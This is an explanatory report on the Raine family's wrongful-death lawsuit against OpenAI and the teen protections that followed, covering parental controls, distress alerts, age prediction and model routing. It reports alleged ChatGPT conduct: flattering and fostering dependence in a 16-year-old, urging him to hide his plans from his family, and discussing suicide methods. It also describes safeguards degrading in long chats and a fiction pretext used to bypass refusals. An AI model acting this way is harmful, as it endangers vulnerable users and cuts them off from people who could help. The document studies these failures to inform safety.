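# OpenAI's teen protections and parental controls after the Raine lawsuit

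## The Raine lawsuit and ChatGPT's protections for minors before it

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five weeks, OpenAI had announced or released linked accounts for parents and teenagers, alerts to parents when a teenager may be at risk of self-harm, and a plan to estimate which users are under 18. The timing suggests that the lawsuit produced these protections, but judging whether it did also requires knowing what the family alleged and what ChatGPT already did for a minor in danger.

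No court has tried the claims. Nisa Khan reported in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on 1 December 2026 that bereaved families were still finding out in a San Francisco courtroom whether the company can be held legally responsible. The account of Adam's conversations comes from his parents' side, and OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit.

### Adam Raine and the seven claims

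Adam was the third of four siblings in an Orange County family. He played basketball, read a great deal and was considering a career in medicine, according to his family's lawyers in Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). His parents describe his use of ChatGPT in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). He started using it regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and numbness, and in December he told it he found the thought of suicide calming. He paid for a subscription from at least January 2025. From that month, the Raines allege, the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him, sometimes referring him to crisis resources and then continuing. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices afterwards.

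Matthew and Maria Raine sued three OpenAI entities, Altman personally, and up to twenty employees and investors whose identities they did not yet know. They filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court (CGC-25-628528) and asked for a jury trial, damages, and court orders that would change ChatGPT.

The Raines sue on seven legal grounds. The first four are claims of design defect and failure to warn, each brought under both strict liability and negligence. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Failure to warn means that the maker did not tell consumers about dangers it knew of or could have known of. Strict liability makes the maker of a defective product responsible for the harm even if it took every care, while negligence requires the Raines to show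 that OpenAI did not take reasonable care. The fifth ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The sixth, wrongful death, covers the parents' own losses. The seventh, a survival action, lets them pursue the claims that Adam could have brought if he had lived.

Strict liability appeals to the family because they would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But it applies to products, so the family risks losing on this ground if a court does not accept that a chatbot is a product. The Raines' lawyers make this claim in a single sentence, and elsewhere use the more cautious phrase "product-like software". On any of the first four grounds, the family must also persuade a jury that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

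### The central allegation

The family's main claims are that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in a way that encouraged him to depend on it, and that the company's systems flagged his messages about self-harm but nobody stopped the conversations or alerted anyone.

The lawyers argue that particular features of ChatGPT encouraged dependence. Its memory, which OpenAI switched on by default, stored personal details and reused them in later replies. The model wrote in the first person, expressed apparent empathy, tended to agree and flatter, and often ended by inviting the user to keep talking. The lawyers argue that a teenager can easily mistake this for care. They also allege that ChatGPT pulled Adam away from his family. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to discover what he was planning and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to let them see it. By March 2025, they say,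 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and the conversations eventually exceeded 650 messages a day.

Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal was not to hold users' attention, although it also said that it tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly. It conceded in the same post that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, fallen short in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That concession supports the Raines' argument that the product was unsafe, but does much less for their claim that OpenAI was trying to hook users. Adam's hours of use show that he relied on ChatGPT heavily, but only evidence from inside the company could show that OpenAI wanted him to.

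OpenAI runs moderation software that gives each message and image a probability of containing self-harm content. According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. Yet the lawyers say no safeguard ended a conversation, notified his parents or required that he be referred to human help.

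The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. This comparison proves little by itself, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide line also mentions suicide. The flag counts are better evidence. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, and raising an alarm at every one of those might produce a great many false alarms. But a rule that acted only on scores above 90% would still have applied 23 times.

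The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. If it did receive that score, the software was less accurate than OpenAI's published figures suggest, and it is also harder to argue that the company had all the information it needed to foresee the danger. The Raines present all these scores as a real-time record, but a court would still have to establish what OpenAI logged at the time and whether anyone there saw it.

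To show that OpenAI could have stepped in, the lawyers compare ChatGPT's handling of suicide with its refusal to provide the full text of copyrighted books. The comparison is fair for refusals. It is weaker support for their larger point that OpenAI should have ended the conversations, because in their examples ChatGPT declines one request and the user can keep typing.

They attribute the difference in treatment to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. Under these rules, they say, the model had to refuse requests about self-harm but also "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant. They blame the contradiction on a rushed launch. Altman allegedly moved GPT-4o's release up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

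### The safeguards that existed

ChatGPT had some protections for minors while Adam was using it, including an age rule. In the terms of use that took effect on 11 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) set a minimum age of 13 and required anyone under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. The terms required users to register with accurate information but included no procedure for a parent to give permission, so in practice the rule relied on teenagers to tell the truth. The same wording appears in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

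OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted the day the Raines sued, gives the fullest account of the other safeguards. It refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to answer with supportive language instead. It had also trained them to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help: the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI also used classifiers, separate programs that label text or images, to block replies that broke the rules. It said this blocking was stricter for minors and for people who had not logged in.

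On 4 August 2025, nearly four months after Adam's death, OpenAI began using a pop-up to ask users in long sessions whether it was a good time to pause. This break reminder included a button to keep chatting.

OpenAI handled threats to others differently from self-harm. If its systems detected a user planning to hurt someone else, a small team of human reviewers looked at the conversation. They could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent and serious, refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. A reasonable argument for that policy is that people may stop confiding in a service that might send police to their homes. But the post describes no process for OpenAI staff to contact anyone else about a user at risk of suicide.

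### Why long conversations weaken them

Apart from the age rule, all the protections available to someone in Adam's position worked inside the chat, and OpenAI admitted on 26 August that they could fail there. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave an example close to the Raines' own account, in which ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A spokesperson repeated the admission the next day in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, adding that the company was reviewing the filing and extended its sympathies to the family.

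OpenAI did not explain the degradation further, but the way language models work suggests an explanation. A model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, and safety training makes some continuations more likely than others. Developers do much of that training on short examples. A message about self-harm at the start of a chat resembles those examples, so the model gives the trained response. After hundreds of intimate messages, the same words are part of a conversation that resembles the examples far less. That conversation also includes the model's own replies, so once the model has made a small concession, another is consistent with what came before. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) describes both mechanisms and reports that safe replies became rarer as conversations lengthened, though the simulated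 user pressed for harmful answers throughout.

A model can also drift from its usual assistant character without being pressed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of an open model, Qwen 3 32B, through 100 simulated conversations in each of several subject areas. The model stayed near its assistant character during coding and writing help but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations, without any deliberate attempt to cause that.

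*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 simulated patients against three chatbots for up to 20 turns each, stopping at the first reply that crossed a professional boundary. The first breach came after an average of 9.21 turns when the patient followed a fixed script and 4.64 when the patient adapted to each answer. The most common breach was a comforting promise that everything would certainly be fine. Neither study tested GPT-4o, and 20 turns is very short compared with the months of conversation in the Raine case, so the studies make OpenAI's admission easier to understand but don't show what happened to Adam.

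The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI missed the problem because it tested for the wrong thing. They write that GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. Both figures come from the system card for GPT-5, the safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. Length may not account for the whole gap, because OpenAI described the second set of tests in that card as more challenging as well as longer.

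OpenAI later re-examined the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 using tests that had not existed when the model launched. Only 50.7% of its replies on emotional reliance and 27.3% of those on mental health followed the company's rules. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the scores are far worse than everyday performance. They still suggest that in the month of the lawsuit the company had no good measure of the kind of failure the Raines were describing.

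Risk can also build up across separate chats, where each request looks harmless alone. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier conversations, even though its memory already carried personal details between them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which the model can use later for a limited time, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company reported that, with these and other changes, safe responses in long suicide and self-harm conversations improved by 50% in its own tests, but it did not give the starting rate.

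### What did not exist

OpenAI had built no way to reach another person when the model and its filters failed to protect a teenager, as its own promises show. On 26 August 2025, the company wrote that it would introduce parental controls "soon". In a later post, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it said that within the next month parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's and receive notifications of acute distress. Neither feature was available when Adam was using ChatGPT or when his parents sued.

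OpenAI said that it applied extra protections when it knew a user was under 18, but did not say how it learned a user's age. The Raines allege that it did not verify ages, and it announced its plan to estimate them only after they sued. By their account, Adam's age was stored in ChatGPT's memory all along. OpenAI did not say in its post whether such an entry would have turned on the stricter filters for minors. Even if it would have, and even if every flag on his messages had been accurate, OpenAI could not have alerted a parent, because none was linked to his account.

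## What OpenAI announced and how each protection works

OpenAI announced the missing protections in stages. It made a few vague promises on the day the Raines sued, released parental controls on 29 September 2025, and began a general rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026.

### The announcements in order

Most of the 26 August post described what ChatGPT already did. OpenAI also promised parental controls and said it was exploring a way for teenagers, with a parent's oversight, to name a trusted emergency contact whom ChatGPT could help them reach. It was also considering a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis. OpenAI gave no dates for any of these plans.

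A week later, on 2 September, OpenAI gave a timeline for its next 120 days of work, through the end of the year. It promised to release the parental controls within a month and said it had begun building them earlier in 2025. They would include linked accounts, distress notifications, age-appropriate rules for ChatGPT's answers, and switches for memory and chat history. OpenAI also planned to pass some sensitive conversations with users of every age to a different kind of model.

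OpenAI followed with two posts on 16 September. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the company would estimate users' ages and added scheduled hours to the coming parental controls. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that these three aims conflict and that OpenAI would put safety first for teenagers. For example, he wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts a suicide, but would not discuss suicide with a teenager even in creative writing. Telling adults from teenagers might mean asking some adults for identity documents, which Altman called a privacy compromise worth making.

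OpenAI released the controls to all ChatGPT users on 29 September, within the month it had promised. The release, described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), differed slightly from the plan. Parents could turn off voice mode and image generation, two options the company had not mentioned before, but the list of settings no longer included chat history.

Age prediction took longer. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that some users were getting emails about it in November 2025. OpenAI announced the general rollout on 20 January 2026 and said the European Union would follow some weeks later.

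### Linking a teenager's account

To link accounts, a parent opens the parental controls page in ChatGPT's settings and sends an invitation to the teenager's email address or phone number. Nothing changes until the teenager accepts. A teenager can also invite a parent. One parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in late November 2026. So in a two-parent family, only one parent can manage the settings and get the alerts.

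Once the teenager accepts, a setting called "Reduce sensitive content" turns on automatically. It reduces graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can turn it off, and other protections for minors stay in place if they do.

The remaining settings are optional. The parent can use their own account to turn off voice mode, image generation and memory, stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations, and set quiet hours. The teenager can see these settings but can't change them while the accounts are linked.

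After a family links accounts, most features stay on unless the parent turns them off. In most places this includes memory, which the Raines' lawyers say encouraged Adam's dependence. OpenAI has changed the default for model training from off, as listed on its earlier help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, to on, as listed on the November 2026 page.

Quiet hours are the strictest of these controls. The parent picks a start and an end time, and ChatGPT doesn't work on the teenager's account in between, whereas the break reminders don't stop use. The limit applies only to the linked account, so a teenager could keep using ChatGPT on a second account that their parents don't know about.

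Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive distress notifications. The arrangement therefore depends on the teenager's continuing consent, which is a weakness because a teenager in crisis may be the least willing to have a parent involved. But if teenagers could not undo the link, more of them might refuse the invitation or open a second account.

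The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. OpenAI notifies the parent, but the parent can't correct the age if ChatGPT gets it wrong. On a help page about turning 18, OpenAI tells parents that only the teenager can verify their age and suggests that they talk to their child about doing so.

### How a distress notification reaches a parent

Of OpenAI's protections, distress notifications come closest to addressing the complaint that nobody acted when Adam's messages were flagged. They are on by default once a parent and teenager link accounts, though it can take a few hours before the system can send one.

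Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. When it finds them, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and an alert on their phone.

The parent gets a short description of the type of concern and, where available, links to support. The notification includes none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript afterwards. In safety guidance from October 2025, OpenAI said it would share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. This privacy may make a teenager more willing to keep the accounts linked, but a parent may have to start a difficult conversation knowing little more than that their child is at risk of self-harm.

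Parents can opt out of the notifications. Teenagers can't, except by unlinking, which sends the parent a notice of its own.

OpenAI may also call the police, though it is not fully clear how firmly it has committed to this. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. On 16 September, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. On 29 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still working out "the right process and circumstances" for doing so, giving the example of an imminent threat to life when it can't reach a parent.

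Altman's promise was also broader than the system OpenAI released. He referred to users under 18 in general, but OpenAI can send a distress notification only to a parent who has linked their account to their teenager's.

The September announcement didn't say how worrying a conversation must be before the software passes it to a reviewer, or how soon a reviewer will look at it. Both matter a great deal. Human review allows a lower threshold than automatic alerts would, since a false flag mostly costs a reviewer some time, but it also delays the alert. OpenAI accepts that some notifications will be false alarms and argues that this is better than staying silent. It also warns parents that the notifications are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. (In 2026 it extended them to some cases of violence and disordered eating.)

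### How age prediction works

Parental controls apply only if a teenager's family links accounts. Otherwise, the teenager's protection depends on whether OpenAI treats them as a minor. Users who give an age under 18 when they sign up get the under-18 experience automatically. Age prediction is meant to identify minors who claimed to be 18 or older.

A model estimates whether each account probably belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The model can also use the general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (November 2026). None of these signals proves a user's age. An account used for algebra problems every afternoon may well belong to a 15-year-old,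 but it could also belong to a maths tutor. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight each signal gets, and it said in January that it was still learning which ones improve accuracy.

ChatGPT applies extra restrictions when the model predicts that a user is a minor, and also when it isn't confident about the user's age or lacks information. In January 2026 these restrictions covered graphic violence; depictions of self-harm; dangerous viral challenges; sexual, romantic or violent role-play; and content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. Since August 2026 OpenAI has called the version for minors ChatGPT for Teens, and it automatically places predicted minors there (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

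An adult whom the model wrongly moves into this version keeps their account and gets an email about the change. To undo it, they verify their age with Persona, an outside company that checks identities. In its January announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a selfie. By November 2026, Persona could ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI never receives them, but it receives the user's date of birth or an estimate of their age. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

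This remedy helps only adults mistaken for teens, who have a reason to complain and a way to correct the error. A 14-year-old whom the model takes for an adult gets no notice and has little reason to report the mistake. The system may also have trouble catching the mistake later. Testers who registered as adults never got the teen version, even after telling ChatGPT they were 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026.

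### How often it gets ages wrong

The only publicly known error rate is second-hand. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* also says the 12% rate applied "at times", so it may not describe the system today.

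According to the same reports, about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the temporary 12% rate applied to all of them, the system would mistake about 12 million minors for adults.

The figure came out because OpenAI also wanted to use age prediction to keep minors out of a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. Its own advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, partly because the members expected teenagers to find a way in. OpenAI postponed the feature in early March. Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers, but it also lets the company loosen the rules for everyone else. Each minor it misses could then be exposed to more than before.

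These reports give no rate for the opposite mistake, treating an adult as a minor. It can be common even when the model is quite accurate, because ChatGPT probably has many more adult users than minors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 1,000,000 users, 100,000 of them minors, and that its model recognises 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so one in three people in the under-18 experience would be an adult, even though the model classified 95% of adults correctly. The other 10,000 minors would still have the adult version.

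OpenAI's rule of restricting users when in doubt means flagging people on weaker evidence, which catches more minors but also restricts more adults. Suppose the service has 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, and the model correctly flags 97% of the minors but wrongly flags 15% of the adults. It would miss only 3,000 minors, but the version meant for minors would contain 135,000 adults and 97,000 minors. Moving the threshold for flagging can't reduce both kinds of mistake at once. To do that, OpenAI would need better signals or proof of age from more people.

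A company that puts teenagers' safety first should accept wrongly restricting more adults in order to miss fewer minors, at least while an adult can fix the mistake with a selfie. But many adults object to sending one. After the January rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that paying adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one Reddit user wrote. Another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. Some suspected that the company was preparing to demand identification from everyone. These complaints show that the system misclassified some adults, but not how often, because adults it classified correctly had no reason to post.

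### Routing distressed conversations

ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses a model for each conversation based on its content. On 2 September, OpenAI also said the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. This would apply to both adults and teenagers, so it would not depend on a linked parent or a correct age.

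A reasoning model works through a problem at some length before it answers. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider written safety rules during that process, a method it calls deliberative alignment. The company said that in its tests these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate into breaking them. Routing conversations to these models is therefore a plausible response to the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, and it could have applied to someone in Adam's position. But it relies on software to detect the distress, and it does not bring another person into the conversation.

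For adults, routing meant that OpenAI could overrule their choice of model at a vulnerable moment. Users had already protested when the company dropped GPT-4o after launching GPT-5 in August 2025. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* took the outcry as a sign of how many people use ChatGPT for their mental health. People who valued GPT-4o for its warmth could now choose it and still get an answer from another model when they were most upset. OpenAI switched models at those moments because its own figures showed GPT-4o doing worse than GPT-5 in mental health emergencies.

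OpenAI also changed the default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards help. By OpenAI's own measure, responses that fell short of what it wanted dropped by 65–80%. This update, too, applied to adults as well as teenagers.

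## Whether the lawsuit produced the measures, and why the family's lawyers objected

There is good evidence that the lawsuit set the timing of OpenAI's announcements. The evidence is mixed on whether it caused the company to build the protections or shaped what they contained, and it differs between parental controls and age prediction.

### The timing of the announcements

OpenAI came close to conceding the point about timing. It wrote in its 26 August post that it had planned to share more "after our next major update", but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had made it important to do so now. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported the filing the same day, so OpenAI faced the lawsuit and the publicity together. Their effects are hard to separate, and there may be little point in trying, since an unpublicized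 lawsuit would have put much less pressure on the company.

The age-prediction posts appeared on 16 September, the day Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee. Halder's *ChatGPT to Introduce Teen Safety Upgrades & ID Verification* puts Altman's announcement a few hours before the hearing. It also calls the plan a direct response to the lawsuit, but the hearing explains the choice of day better. The hearing covered more than the Raine case; Tech Policy Press described it as the first major hearing by US lawmakers on the safety of AI chatbots, with three parents among the witnesses. Still, Raine was there because of what he alleged against OpenAI, so his lawsuit also contributed to the pressure on the company.

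### What OpenAI had begun before the lawsuit

OpenAI's account is the main evidence that it was already building the controls before the lawsuit. On 2 September, OpenAI wrote that its work on distress was "already" underway and that earlier in the year it had begun building "more ways for families to use ChatGPT together". That phrase could equally describe parental controls or a shared family subscription. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in saying that it had started early, because it was facing a wrongful death claim. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on 14 October, OpenAI added that it had informally consulted experts "earlier this year" about which controls to build first and how to word the alerts to parents. Those consultations could have taken place in September, after the lawsuit was filed.

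The best evidence of OpenAI's plans before the lawsuit is its 4 August post introducing break reminders. 9to5Mac (2025) reported on the post the same day, which confirms the date. OpenAI also wrote that it was developing tools to detect distress and setting up an advisory group that would include experts in youth development. It mentioned neither parental controls nor age prediction. A post about healthy use would have been a natural place to announce either one if it had been close to release.

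Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They found that Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails in March 2025 from users who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In June, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. So OpenAI was working on the general problem at least two months before the Raines sued.

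The same investigation gives a reason to doubt that distress notifications were far along. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Distress notifications need exactly that kind of search, so OpenAI must have added it later. (This doesn't contradict the Raines' claim that software scored Adam's messages for self-harm. Software can score every message without anyone looking at the results, which is roughly what the family alleges.)

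OpenAI also moved quickly, taking 34 days to go from promising parental controls "soon" to offering them to every user, with account linking, a set of switches and trained reviewers for the alerts. That would be fast for work started from nothing, so the claim of a head start is plausible. OpenAI had probably designed or built some of the family features by August, and the lawsuit made them a higher priority. It may have added the alerts later.

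The lawsuit may have done more to bring about age prediction. Nothing OpenAI published before the lawsuit shows that it was building such a system for ChatGPT, and on 29 September it still described the system as work for the coming months. But by then OpenAI was also under pressure from several other sources.

Some critics thought only outside pressure could have moved the company. Sacha Haworth, director of the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project (2025), wrote the day after the filing that chief executives like Altman may have the tools to prevent harm but "lack the will and common decency". The June presentation is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because people inside OpenAI were trying to fix the problem. But their work may not have been a priority until the company was sued.

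### Other pressures on OpenAI

OpenAI had reason to worry about teenagers and liability before August 2025. In autumn 2024, a bereaved family sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's free speech protections covered its chatbots' output. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced parental controls similar to those OpenAI later planned, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), so OpenAI also had a product to imitate. This weakens the case that the Raine lawsuit was necessary, but lawsuits may still have mattered, since Character.AI introduced its controls after being sued.

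Researchers were adding to the pressure. A study published in the last week of August by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found inconsistencies in how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answered questions about suicide. Davies (2025), in *OpenAI puts parental controls in ChatGPT*, reported on the study and on an announcement Meta made on 2 September, the same day as OpenAI's. Meta, which the Raines had not sued, said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers. The fact that both companies changed course on the same day suggests that the whole industry was under pressure.

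The attorneys general of California and Delaware then wrote to OpenAI on 5 September with concerns about how safe its products were for young people. Both were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which gave them unusual leverage over the company. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they assess and limit the harm their chatbots may do to children.

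These interventions came too late to explain the promise of parental controls, but they may have affected the details, and they came before the age-prediction posts. OpenAI credited both attorneys general and the child-safety group Common Sense Media with informing its approach. Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025) placed the age-prediction news in the context of new research and "a handful of lawsuits", which describes the situation in mid-September more fairly than any single-cause account.

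### How far the lawsuit shaped the measures

If the lawsuit shaped the content of the protections, they should resemble what the family asked for. *Raine v. OpenAI* ends with a list of eight orders the family wants the court to give OpenAI. The table compares them with what OpenAI had released or announced by 30 September 2025, the day after parental controls came out.

| Order the Raines requested | Position on 30 September 2025 |
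|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification for ChatGPT users, immediately | Not in place; OpenAI was still building age prediction |
| Parental consent and parental controls for all minor users | Controls available, but only for linked accounts; the terms required a parent's permission without a procedure for giving it |
| Automatic end to a conversation when it turns to self-harm or suicide methods | Not announced; OpenAI's plan was to send some distressed conversations to a reasoning model |
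| Mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Distress notifications for linked accounts only, after human review; parents could opt out |
| Hard-coded refusals of questions about methods, with no way around them | Trained refusals and filters; OpenAI warned that people could bypass its guardrails |
| Clear, prominent warnings about psychological dependency | Break reminders, which did not mention dependency |
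| No marketing to minors without appropriate safety disclosures | A new resource page for parents, but no announced commitment on marketing |
| Quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor | Outside advisers, but no announced audits or monitor |

OpenAI had partly met the requests for parental controls and reports to parents, but it had not accepted a duty to verify ages, end conversations or submit to audits. Those duties would have restricted the company most, whereas with parental controls it could decide how they worked and leave families to switch them on. The Raines also asked for the deletion of models and training data derived from minors' conversations obtained without appropriate safeguards. The closest measure OpenAI offered was a setting that lets parents keep a teenager's conversations out of future training.

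The similarities alone are weak evidence of influence, because OpenAI promised parental controls on the day of the filing and they were an obvious choice anyway. The change over the following week is better evidence. On 26 August, the company was considering letting teenagers choose an emergency contact. A week later, it promised to notify parents directly, which is much closer to the order the family wanted.

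Altman's ban on discussing suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing, also closely matches the Raines' allegations. Matthew Raine told senators in written answers (*Questions for the Record*, 2025) that when ChatGPT resisted his son's questions, it asked whether he was writing fiction, and that it dropped its warnings once he said he was building a character. Altman's rule would close that gap. He may have had other cases in mind, since pretending to write fiction is a well-known way around a chatbot's restrictions, but the match is close enough that the Raines' allegations very likely influenced the rule.

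### The objections of the lawyers and the family

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, dismissed the 2 September plan the day OpenAI published it. Davies quotes him calling it "vague promises to do better" and an attempt by the company's crisis managers to change the subject. The next day, according to Quartz, he accused Altman of "hiding behind the company's blog". "Vague" was fair at the time, because OpenAI had not explained, for example, what would trigger an alert to a parent. It was less fair by the end of the month, when parents could use the controls, although OpenAI still hadn't published the threshold for an alert.

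Edelson also demanded that Altman either state unequivocally that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw it at once. Either answer would have helped Edelson's clients, because withdrawing ChatGPT would have looked like an admission, and vouching for it would have contradicted OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Altman's failure to choose is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

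In his *Written Testimony* to the Senate subcommittee, Matthew Raine (2025) made a narrower version of the demand, saying that OpenAI should pull GPT-4o from the market if it couldn't guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. No company could guarantee that a chatbot will never fail, but this version is harder to dismiss because OpenAI could have withdrawn the model that did worse in its own tests. It had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, yet it still offered GPT-4o.

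Raine called the company's first post "thin promises" and objected to its 120-day timetable. He argued that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing through in a week but needed months to save children's lives. The contrast is effective, but it leaves out that OpenAI had promised the parental controls within a month and met that deadline.

Raine also cited Altman's estimate, from an interview with Tucker Carlson, that 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. Raine told the senators that OpenAI knows who these people are, but the estimate doesn't show that, because a company can estimate a total without being able to identify anyone in it. His better evidence is the claim that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages and nobody contacted the family.

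In October, after OpenAI released parental controls, Raine wrote that the company had begun to introduce "some limited new safeguards" but that he remained concerned. He called it "offensive" to shift responsibility to parents for a product whose design endangers its users. His objection is consistent with the lawsuit, which faults OpenAI for having no parental controls. Raine also alleges that OpenAI released a product that wasn't safe without a parent's supervision, and adding controls wouldn't fix that.

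The Raines' own experience is the strongest argument for this view. They thought ChatGPT was a study tool, and when they got into Adam's phone after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. Parents who see no danger have little reason to link accounts, so controls that parents must switch on mostly help families who are already worried. Even if the controls had existed in 2024, the Raines might never have used them. It therefore matters that the complaint asks for consent and controls for *all* minor users, and for warnings that would tell parents there is something to worry about.

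Raine's standard is stricter than anything OpenAI promised for parental controls. He wrote that minors and ChatGPT should not have conversations about self-harm at all, partly because those conversations take the place of people who could intervene. A strict rule would remove the long, intimate exchanges at the centre of the lawsuit. But it could also make distress notifications less effective, because they depend on teenagers revealing their distress to ChatGPT, and a teenager who learns that the chat will shut down may stop mentioning it. OpenAI could reduce this problem by alerting a parent before the conversation ends, and the Raines asked for both the alert and the shutdown.

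### More favourable views

The most positive assessment came from Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who called the controls "a good starting point" in a statement that OpenAI included in its announcement. He added that they were only part of the solution and worked best alongside family rules and regular conversations. OpenAI had consulted his organisation, so his assessment was not fully independent. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *AI chatbots putting children at risk, internet safety expert says* reported that Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, had warned early in the month that the plans fell short.

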